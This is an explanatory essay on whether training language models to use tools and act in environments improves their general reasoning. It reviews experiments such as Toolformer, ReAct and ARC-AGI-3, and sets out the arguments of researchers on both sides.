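# Whether learning to use tools makes language models more generally intelligent

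## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. On its own, a language model only produces text. Since about 2021, developers have been connecting models to tools, which are external programs or services that a model can call, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a file system. The model, its tools and the software that passes results back to it make up a tool-augmented language model. These systems now take on agentic tasks, which run over many steps. At each step, the model acts, receives the result and chooses what to do next.

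Developers also train models directly on agentic tasks, and researchers disagree about what this training does. Some think it improves reasoning in general, even on problems where the model has no tools, which would make learning to use tools a way to increase general intelligence. Others think that tools let a model do more without changing the model itself much, or that the trained skills mostly don't transfer to other kinds of tasks. Experiments can settle much of this disagreement if they separate several factors that usually change together.

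### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers expose a network to billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). For a language model, a mistake is a poor prediction of the next token. This stage produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained for any particular job.

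The base model then goes through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers adjust the model's weights so that it imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running tests.

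A model that learns web search by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) copies someone else's sequence of queries. Under reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own sequences, and training strengthens the ones that ended in a right answer, even if no person would have searched that way. If interacting with the world teaches a model to reason, the effect is more likely to appear under RL, because the results of the model's own actions change its weights. But developers also use RL without tools to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and this has raised scores in mathematics, coding and science. So when a model improves during tool training that uses RL, the improvement may come entirely from the RL.

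### How a tool call works

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take. The model only writes a structured request. Other software carries it out, and the output goes back into the conversation. The model then continues from this longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or meets another stopping condition.

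Suppose a user asks for the current temperature in San Francisco in degrees Fahrenheit. The model first writes a thought saying that its training data cannot contain today's weather and that it needs to look it up. It then writes a tool call. In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the tool is `get_weather` and the input is "San Francisco, CA". The model stops generating while the harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, sends the request to the weather service and adds the reply to the text. The reply is that it is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. The model then continues from the text, which now includes this figure. It calculates 15 × 9/5 + 32 = 59, or sends the calculation to a calculator tool, and answers 59 degrees.

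Even this small task requires two skills. The model must know the tool's name and the format of its input, and it must judge that a lookup is necessary, that the reply is in the wrong unit, and that one step remains. Only the second skill looks much like reasoning, but tool training improves both. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact signatures of some standard tools, and that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Part of what a model gains from tool training is evidently familiarity with particular tools.

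The lookup and the sum also differ in how much training could help with them. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tools that give a model abilities it lacks from tools that help with work it could attempt alone. Training cannot put today's weather into the model's weights, but a model could get better at arithmetic by practising with a calculator and keep the improvement once the calculator is gone. The dispute about reasoning concerns cases like the arithmetic one.

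This approach developed between 2021 and 2023. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser, using about 6,000 human demonstrations and then people's preferences between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) kept skills in separate modules, with a router that sent each question to a language model, a calculator or a database. This was partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability while a model trains on a new one. Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to alternate thoughts, actions and observations. On the fact-checking test Fever, this method scored 60.9, against 56.3 for reasoning alone and 58.9 for acting alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on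 two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4, against 29.4 for reasoning alone. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), traced success on sequential tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test problems. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model insert candidate tool calls into its own training text, kept only those whose results lowered the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold, and trained the model on the text with those calls included.

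### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The feedback claim is that gains in tool use and interaction with the world cause gains in general reasoning. General reasoning means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across subjects, measured without tools unless stated otherwise. Because the claim is causal, it implies that a model trained with tools reasons better than it would have after the same amount of training without them.

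People often defend two weaker claims that a sceptic about the feedback claim can accept. The first is that a model with tools solves more problems than the same model without them. This is true, and theorists have proved a version of it, but someone with a calculator also gets more sums right without becoming better at arithmetic. The second is that models which use tools well tend to reason well. This is also true, since scores on the two kinds of benchmark rise together, but a larger network or better pre-training data could raise both scores even if tool use had no effect on reasoning.

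The field's slogans add to the confusion. Yao and colleagues described their method as letting a model "reason to act" and "act to reason", and within a single task the model does both, using each observation in its next thought. But in their main experiments the weights stayed fixed, so the model was unchanged after the task, whereas the feedback claim is about a change that lasts.

Such a change would be a case of transfer, which is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can be positive or negative, and the tasks can be closely or distantly related. Karpas and colleagues measured transfer between closely related tasks when they trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. After training only on addition questions, the system got 96% of subtraction questions and 97% of multiplication questions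 right, but 48% of division questions. Training on numbers written as digits gave 16% accuracy on numbers written as words, while training on words gave 99% accuracy on digits. These results would have been hard to predict, even though the tasks were so similar.

The feedback claim requires transfer between much less similar tasks, for example from operating a web shop to solving a geometry problem. A model that practises with one search engine and then does better with another has learned something useful, but this improvement is little reason to expect it to do better at geometry.

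### Which general intelligence?

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no settled meaning. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser reports OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model. Some researchers in the article think AGI arrived years earlier, while others think essential faculties are still missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who favors an earlier date, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

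Three meanings of general intelligence matter most for the question of tools. The first is breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency at each, and tests for this with the kinds of cognitive batteries that psychologists give to people. The second comes from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at novel tasks. The third is learning from experience, which means remembering earlier attempts and doing better because of them. *A Definition of AGI* covers part of this under long-term memory, where it found the models of 2025 badly deficient.

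The choice of definition can decide whether a model counts as more intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under psychometric or skill-acquisition definitions. One person did the scoring, so a second judge may disagree on the details, but the same split could easily arise over tool training. If such training halved the number of attempts a model needed to master a new game but left its exam scores unchanged, the model would have become more intelligent by Chollet's definition but hardly at all by the breadth definition. General reasoning, as defined above, lies between the two because it involves unfamiliar problems across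 a range of subjects.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model takes a reasoning test before and after tool training. An identical copy of the starting model trains on the same questions for the same length of time, but without tools.

| | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 |
| After tool training | 52 | 75 |
| Twin, after training without tools | 50 | not tested |

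Training raised the model's score without tools by 12 points, and this is the result that bears directly on the feedback claim. Training also raised the score with tools by 15 points, which is a real improvement in what the whole system can do but doesn't directly test the claim. The 35-point difference between the untrained model without tools (40) and the trained model with them (75) overstates the effect of training, because switching the tools on before any training already added 20 points.

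The twin gained 10 points from practicing the same questions without a tool, so tool training accounts for only (52 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 2 points of the model's 12-point gain. If the twin had reached 55, the difference would be −3, and tool training would have been the worse use of the time even though the model still improved by 12 points.

A two-point difference may also be due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 3.2 if the models' errors are independent. Distinguishing a two-point effect from zero would require a much longer test and preferably several training runs. "Equally long" also needs a careful definition, because attempts that use tools tend to run longer, so twins trained for the same number of steps may differ considerably in computation.

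### What a good test needs

The minimum evidence is a no-tool test, in which a tool-trained model works without its tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) includes one. Its training method, CARL, teaches models when to call a tool. With tools removed, trained models of both sizes tested scored within noise of the models they started from on standard benchmarks, so the training neither visibly harmed nor improved their reasoning. The paper has no comparison model that spent the same effort on tool-free practice, so the result doesn't show whether such practice would have achieved more.

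An equally trained control fills that gap, and Schick and colleagues included one in 2023. They trained one copy of a model on text with tool calls inserted and another on the same text without the calls. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original model scored 7.5 and the control 9.6. The tool-trained model scored 14.8 with its tools disabled and 40.4 with them on. Training on the tool calls therefore added about 5 points over the control, while turning the tools on added about 26 more. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many examples of calls and results improved the model's own mathematics. That is plausible, but the calls also contained worked sums missing from the control's text, so reading more arithmetic could explain the gain just as well as learning to use a calculator.

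An experiment in *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) comes closer to the invented twin. Kim and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about three-dimensional space from photographs, with a tool for zooming in on part of the image. The model used the tool in roughly 20% of its attempts early in training and about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy kept rising, to 59.2%. An otherwise identical model, with the tool banned throughout, reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues read the gap as a sign that tools act like scaffolding, useful during training and dispensable afterwards, which is a small-scale version of the feedback claim. But the gap is 1.1 points, and both models began from a version that had already learned to use the tool, so the banned twin also had some tool experience.

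The test questions in that experiment were also of the same general kind as the training questions. A test of the feedback claim has to include tasks in subjects and formats that the tool training did not cover. *Toolformer* shows that the choice of task can greatly change the result. With tools disabled, its model beat the control by 5.7 points on MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems, and by 0.4 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

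Finally, the result should hold in more than one model family. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The cause is still disputed, but the Qwen model may have already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Both the zoom-tool experiment and the CARL no-tool test used Qwen2.5 models.

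## The case that acting on the world improves general reasoning

The early experiments found gains of at most about six points when models were tested without tools. But many researchers expect much larger gains once models train on longer and more varied tasks, and they point to four mechanisms. An environment can check answers that no person has written down. Long tasks may train habits that help with any hard problem. A wide variety of environments may keep models from succeeding with narrow tricks. Successful runs with tools can become training data for the next model. Any of these could work while the others fail, so each needs its own test. So far, proponents have argued mostly from past systems and analogies rather than from no-tool tests with an equally trained control.

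### Why choosing actions might help a model learn

The more general argument behind all of this comes from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern uses "Tool AI" for a system that only computes answers for people to act on, such as Google Maps suggesting a route. The "tool" is the AI itself, not a program it calls. An "Agent AI" acts on its own and learns from what happens. Some people had proposed building only Tool AIs, for safety. Gwern replies that these would be less intelligent and less useful than Agent AIs, because an algorithm that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database or the internet.

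Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match a Tool AI. An agent can choose to only report its answer, so it does equally well where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Even then, it covers only an agent that can still act, so the advantage is like that of a person who gets more sums right with a calculator. Gwern concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two kinds of AI equally intelligent.

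The argument about choosing data is closer to the feedback claim, because what a model learns from the data stays in its weights. Suppose a learner must find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". If the examples are at random positions, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the point to within ε. If it can choose the positions, it can test the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, which halves the interval, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000. Gwern cites reductions of this kind from research on active learning, in which a system picks its own training examples.

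Being able to choose actions matters even more when success is rare. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system couldn't learn to grip by studying it. An agent controlling the arm can try its best sequence of movements, see how close it came to a grip, and vary the sequence. Data from human experts has a different gap, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and a model trained only on their work gets no examples of recovering from them.

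Gwern admits that agents are harder to build, need more computation to train and may need more data overall. Most of the essay's examples are image classifiers, game players and statistical trials, where choosing data makes a system better at the task it chose the data for. Showing that the system also improves at other tasks requires a further argument, which the four mechanisms are meant to provide.

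### Answers that the environment can check

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that when a person rates a model's answer before seeing its consequences, the model cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They propose using a grounded reward instead, which is a signal from the environment. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but if somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, a recipe the expert would have rejected may turn out to be good.

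For a language model, this would mean RL on problems that have no written solution. A proof checker or a test suite scores the attempts, and as the model improves, it moves on to problems it couldn't solve before. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

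In a thought experiment by Silver and Sutton, an agent trained only on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing predictions against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton expect an agent to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

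AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from checked experience can take a system far beyond its human examples within mathematics. But AlphaZero and its relatives had practically unlimited checked experience in Go, chess and video games, and their skill did not extend beyond those games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents never progressed from simulations with a precise reward to open-ended problems. They expect that combining this kind of learning with the breadth of language models will make that possible, so even they do not expect checked experience alone to produce generality.

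DeepSeek-R1, a language model that Silver and Sutton cite as another success for self-generated data, learned from checked answers without using tools. This mechanism therefore favours tool use only if a model learns more from results that arrive during an attempt, such as an error message halfway through a program, than from the score at the end. Suppose two otherwise identical models were trained on the same problems with the same final checker, but only one used tools. If they did equally well on a test without tools, the gains would be due to the checker.

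The mechanism should also improve models in subjects where no program can check the answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this is already happening. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*), he reported substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but gave no figures. He had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to master everything a program can check but make only incomplete progress on the rest. Rising scores in mathematics and code alongside flat scores on work that a program can't check would indicate this.

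### Habits that long tasks might train

A long task gives a model a much stronger reason to check its work than a short question does. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps. It completes a 5-step task 95% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it learns to catch half of its mistakes, its success rate rises by about 2 percentage points on the short task and by 24 points, to 61%, on the long one. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that raises the score, so the long task rewards checking about ten times as much. Long tasks should also reward remembering the goal and tracking what has changed, and these habits would be as useful in a long proof as in a long program.

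Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed "replication training" to target such habits in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. In replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Grading is simple because a computer can run both programs and compare them. To reproduce a 10,000-line encryption program, a model would have to follow instructions exactly, find and fix its earlier mistakes, and keep going when a version only looks good enough.

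John Schulman also sees poor checking as a weakness of current models. He co-founded OpenAI, led the training work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In a discussion published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive, because its judgment is worse or it cannot check itself well enough. He has also argued that chat was never a route to AGI, according to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, which paraphrases a thread of his from September 2026. On this account, improving a model's conversational ability does not automatically make it more generally intelligent. That would explain why developers have looked beyond chat, but it leaves open whether acting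 on the world is what chat training lacked.

If long tasks train general habits, the gains should grow with the length of the problem. A model trained on long programming tasks should improve more on ten-page proofs than on one-line questions, with no tools in either case. It should also handle tasks longer than any in its training. Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten, who took part in the same discussion, attributes RL's steady progress partly to this second effect, as 张雅琦 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

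The opposite finding would be that a model checks its work only in the software it trained with. It would run the tests after every change to a program but hand in a proof without rereading it. Barnett and colleagues half expect this, and doubt that replication training would make a model competent at management or at planning outside narrow areas of software.

### Variety that makes narrow tricks unprofitable

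An agent that trains in a single web shop may learn that the cheapest item is always listed first. If it trains in 1,000 environments and this trick works in only one, the trick earns a reward in at most 0.1% of attempts, while comparing prices works in every shop. Training then strengthens the general method much more often than the trick. This argument holds only if the environments are too varied for the network to store a separate trick for each one, and nobody knows in advance how much variety that takes.

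Amodei bases his confidence on what happened in pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1, he told Patel, learned from a small and mostly literary collection of text, and getting better at predicting that text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model could continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen the task in that form. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds RL environments to get the same generalisation, "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill".

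Barnett and colleagues make the same comparison with a later model, GPT-3. It could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, while earlier models had needed separate training for each task. In June 2025 they judged that RL was still at the earlier stage, with models' abilities deteriorating quickly outside the training environments, and they called for thousands of diverse environments. They estimated that the roughly 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. An RL run with a thousand times the computation, comparable to the largest pre-training budgets, would need about 6,000 years of tasks at the same settings. They gave 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, similar to the total human effort behind the game *GTA V*.

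The history of GPT is suggestive, but variety was not the only thing that changed between GPT-1 and GPT-2, which was more than ten times as large. The analogy is also weaker because the web already contained text on nearly every subject, whereas somebody has to build each environment and write its scoring rule. Replication training would supply enough environments by having models clone existing software, but cloning thousands of programs might still amount to one kind of work.

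Amodei also reported that performance on a wide range of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time, as it does on mathematics contests, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. This is evidence that RL keeps improving performance on the tasks it trains, but it doesn't show whether those gains transfer to other tasks.

A direct test would hold the total number of attempts fixed and vary the number of environments. If variety matters, a model trained with 100 attempts in each of 1,000 environments should do better in an unfamiliar one than a model trained with 10,000 attempts in each of ten. To support the feedback claim, the first model should also do better on a test without tools. Equal scores would mean that practice alone explained the gains, and an advantage only in environments similar to the training ones would suggest broader coverage rather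 than general skill. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that failure at full scale would mean models became extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap remained between them and the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because he already sees RL generalise in practice.

### Successful runs as training data

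The remaining mechanism works across generations of models. A model attempts many problems with its tools, and a checker keeps the attempts that succeed. Developers train the next model on these attempts. That model starts out more capable, so it solves harder problems and produces better training data. *Toolformer* did one round of this when it kept only the tool calls that improved its predictions. Silver and Sutton argue that repetition is essential because a stronger agent quickly outgrows any fixed method of generating data, so the data has to improve along with the agent.

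Training a model on records of an earlier model's tool use could improve its reasoning without tools, because the records include what the tools returned. A model that learns to predict a program's output from its code, or the likely result of a search, may later need the tool less often. The records also show how the earlier model responded when a test failed, which finished human work rarely shows.

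Millidge attributes much of recent progress to this mechanism. In 张's account of Millidge's explanation, developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data between pre-training and RL, which takes a model about 80% of the way to its final level. RL then refines an already good model. If that estimate is right, comparing a model before and after RL misses most of what the data from earlier models contributed.

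The loop can stall in several ways. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, a developer gets about one useful record per 200 attempts, and if it never succeeds, the checker has nothing to keep. Training on the records can also damage a model. O'Neill said that catastrophic forgetting sets in after hundreds of small SFT updates. RL changes the weights much less, which protects earlier abilities but also limits how much new knowledge it can add. Schulman has seen RL-trained models lose variety, reusing the same plots and character names in their stories. If successful attempts also come to resemble one another, each generation has less to learn from the last.

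The mechanism predicts that no-tool scores will keep rising over several rounds, including on problems that earlier generations never solved. A plateau after one or two rounds would be evidence against it. A control would also be evidence against it if the next model learned just as much from records of successful tool-free reasoning, matched in number and difficulty. That result would mean that the loop works without tools.

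### Whether to start from a language model

The proponents disagree most about what should do the learning. In their joint essay, Silver and Sutton credit human data with giving AI its breadth and say that today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. They also think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for reasoning, and expect agents to find more efficient ones through experience. Sutton is more doubtful about language models in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, also call synthetic data "a big mistake" there, arguing that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Their objection applies directly to the practice Millidge describes, but not to learning from an agent's own contact with the world.

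Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is at the other extreme. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". New companies also reflect the split. Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

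Patel put to Amodei a version of Sutton's doubt, that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that pre-training also differs from how people learn, since models read trillions of words and people do not, yet it produced general abilities. He granted that the difference in efficiency is a real puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. People inherit a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random weights, so he places its training somewhere between evolution and individual learning. He added that a trained model learns well from material within its context, the text it can take into account at one time.

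Patel replied to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that imitation and RL are less different than they appear. In his view, predicting the next token is RL with an episode one token long, and the knowledge a model gains from it makes later learning from real results easier. AlphaProof fits this view because it started from human proofs.

These positions call for different evidence. Amodei expects a model trained on many environments to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar problems, which a no-tool test can measure. Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning after release. A model with fixed weights and excellent no-tool scores would confirm Amodei's expectation but lack the ability Sutton considers essential.

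## The case that tool use and general reasoning stay separate

Researchers doubt the feedback claim for three different reasons. Some think a model already has most of the ability that tools seem to give it. Others think training produces skills that work mainly on tasks similar to those in training. Still others think today's language models lack something that tool use cannot supply. These views lead to different predictions, and anyone who holds one has good reason to reject the other two.

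### Tools release ability that is already there

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that much of what looks like new ability in a model was already there. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he asks the reader to imagine answering a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, and they would do far better with a scratchpad, even though they would know no more mathematics. Early users of language models demanded the same kind of instant answers. Aschenbrenner calls removing such handicaps "unhobbling" and counts tools as one form of it, along with written-out reasoning, longer context and better post-training.

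He reports large gains. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test made from real software engineering work, but it solved 14 to 23% inside an agent harness called Devin. On agentic tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5% and the version OpenAI first launched scored 20%. Better post-training, tools and harnesses later raised this to nearly 40%. Strictly, not all of this improvement comes from releasing ability the model already had, because post-training changes the model's weights, which a harness does not, and the rise from 20% to nearly 40% combines the effects of both.

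Aschenbrenner expected even more from longer thinking. At 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of human thought, while millions would equal months. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more computation in training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth about 2,000 times more training (10^(4/1.2) ≈ 2,150). Aschenbrenner rounded this down to 1,000, which he compared very roughly to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He guessed that a small amount of RL might teach a model to plan and correct itself, because it "already has most of the raw capabilities".

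Researchers can check whether a model had an ability before agentic training by giving the base model many attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and agentic training raises this to 60%, a thirtyfold improvement. In 100 attempts, the base model would have solved the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, so training mostly made an existing ability reliable. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If Aschenbrenner is right, base models will catch up with trained ones as k grows, a better harness will raise scores without any training, and most of the gain from tools will disappear when the tools are removed.

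A result from September 2026 fits the prediction about harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes running Astra in two harnesses. One kept only the notes that Astra chose to write, while the other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights. Aschenbrenner had included poor long-term memory in his 2024 list of handicaps. But the harness can't explain why Astra was already so much better than earlier models. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra muddles the benchmarks but speeds up the AGI forecast").

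Aschenbrenner's idea of "release" allowed for fast progress. He expected the underlying ability to grow through more computation and better algorithms, with a best guess of a 100,000-fold increase in effective computation in the four years after GPT-4. He forecast AGI, meaning a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher, by 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they do arrive then, Aschenbrenner's date will have been about right, but that won't show whether tool training contributed to the underlying ability.

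AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner thought that language models would need an equivalent of the second step to surpass human intelligence, which is close to what Silver and Sutton propose. He was therefore more sceptical about what tools had done by 2024 than about what learning from action could do.

### Skills that stay near the training tasks

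Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that models' underlying ability is much weaker than their test scores suggest. In an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. Sutskever finds this hard to reconcile with the same models' results on very difficult tests. One of his explanations is that developers choose RL environments with the public benchmarks in mind. If models also generalise poorly, they will improve much more on those benchmarks than elsewhere.

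Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and generate variations on them.

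The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the students also differ in talent. The second student did well after little practice because of what Sutskever calls the "it" factor. The extra 9,900 hours may have taught the first student something of wider use, even though a high score after 10,000 hours is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score after 100. Finding out would require knowing how good that student would have been without the extra hours. The equally trained control solves this problem for models.

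Sutskever also argues that people probably have a better method of learning than models, not just a better starting point. Evolution prepared people to see and move, so robots may be slower to learn to grip only because they started with less. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and Sutskever thinks people are still better than models at learning these subjects. His argument partly answers Amodei's comparison of training with evolution, which may explain why models need so much data to learn about the physical world but is less convincing for algebra.

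These arguments rely on a distinction between skill and intelligence that Chollet draws in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He treats skill as the output of intelligence, and argues that measuring intelligence requires accounting for a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the task requires it to generalise. With unlimited experience, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise. The thousands of environments that Barnett and colleagues call for could therefore raise scores on every existing benchmark without increasing intelligence in Chollet's sense. Chollet also said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, a remark reprinted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026).

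If Sutskever and Chollet are right about current training, a model should do worse the less a test resembles its training tasks. It should also need much more trial and error than a person in a truly new environment. ARC-AGI-3 tests the second prediction. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. Before the launch, it expected models to need many more actions than people, even on the levels the models solved. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

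This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't learn new tasks efficiently, especially since the people who designed the test expected the opposite result. It is much weaker evidence for the feedback claim. The count covers only the actions Astra took inside each game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it would have acquired part of its efficiency before the test. The count also leaves out how much Astra reasoned between actions. Even if all the efficiency is real, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it came from agentic training, better pre-training or something else.

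Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his date for AGI closer. That is consistent with his definition, because he said efficiency at new tasks would count. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. In his interview, nine months before these results, Sutskever said he believed human-like generalisation was achievable and that he had ideas about how, which he couldn't discuss. His company's plans depend on such ideas, so he has a commercial interest in the view that current methods fall short.

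### Something that present models lack

Sutton agrees with the proponents that an agent becomes intelligent by acting and learning from the results, but he denies that a language model does this. He argued in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a model trained on text learns what a person would say next, while an intelligent agent needs to know what will happen next. He also argued that such a model has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one of its actions better than another. Patel objected that a model trained by RL on Olympiad problems has the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but considers it a special case, because the consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

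Sutton was just as sceptical about transfer, and said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a way to solve the training problems, but when several ways would work, nothing in it favours the one that also works on other problems. When a model does generalise well, he credits researchers who kept trying variations until one succeeded.

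Patel replied that coding agents were producing better designs over time, even though many different programs can meet the same specification. Sutton's explanation covers this case too, and his position is hard to refute because he can credit researchers with any success. But researchers can measure whether training on one task improves another regardless of who deserves the credit, even if a proponent had to try 50 variations to find a training method that transfers.

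Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, a summary of a lecture Sutton gave in 2025, lists what he thinks AI needs, including continual learning, planning, a way to learn how to generalise, and world models, which are internal representations that predict how an environment will respond to actions. In their 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed emphasised continual learning most. A language model's weights stop changing once developers release it. Adding text to its context changes its current state, but Javed doesn't count that as learning. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

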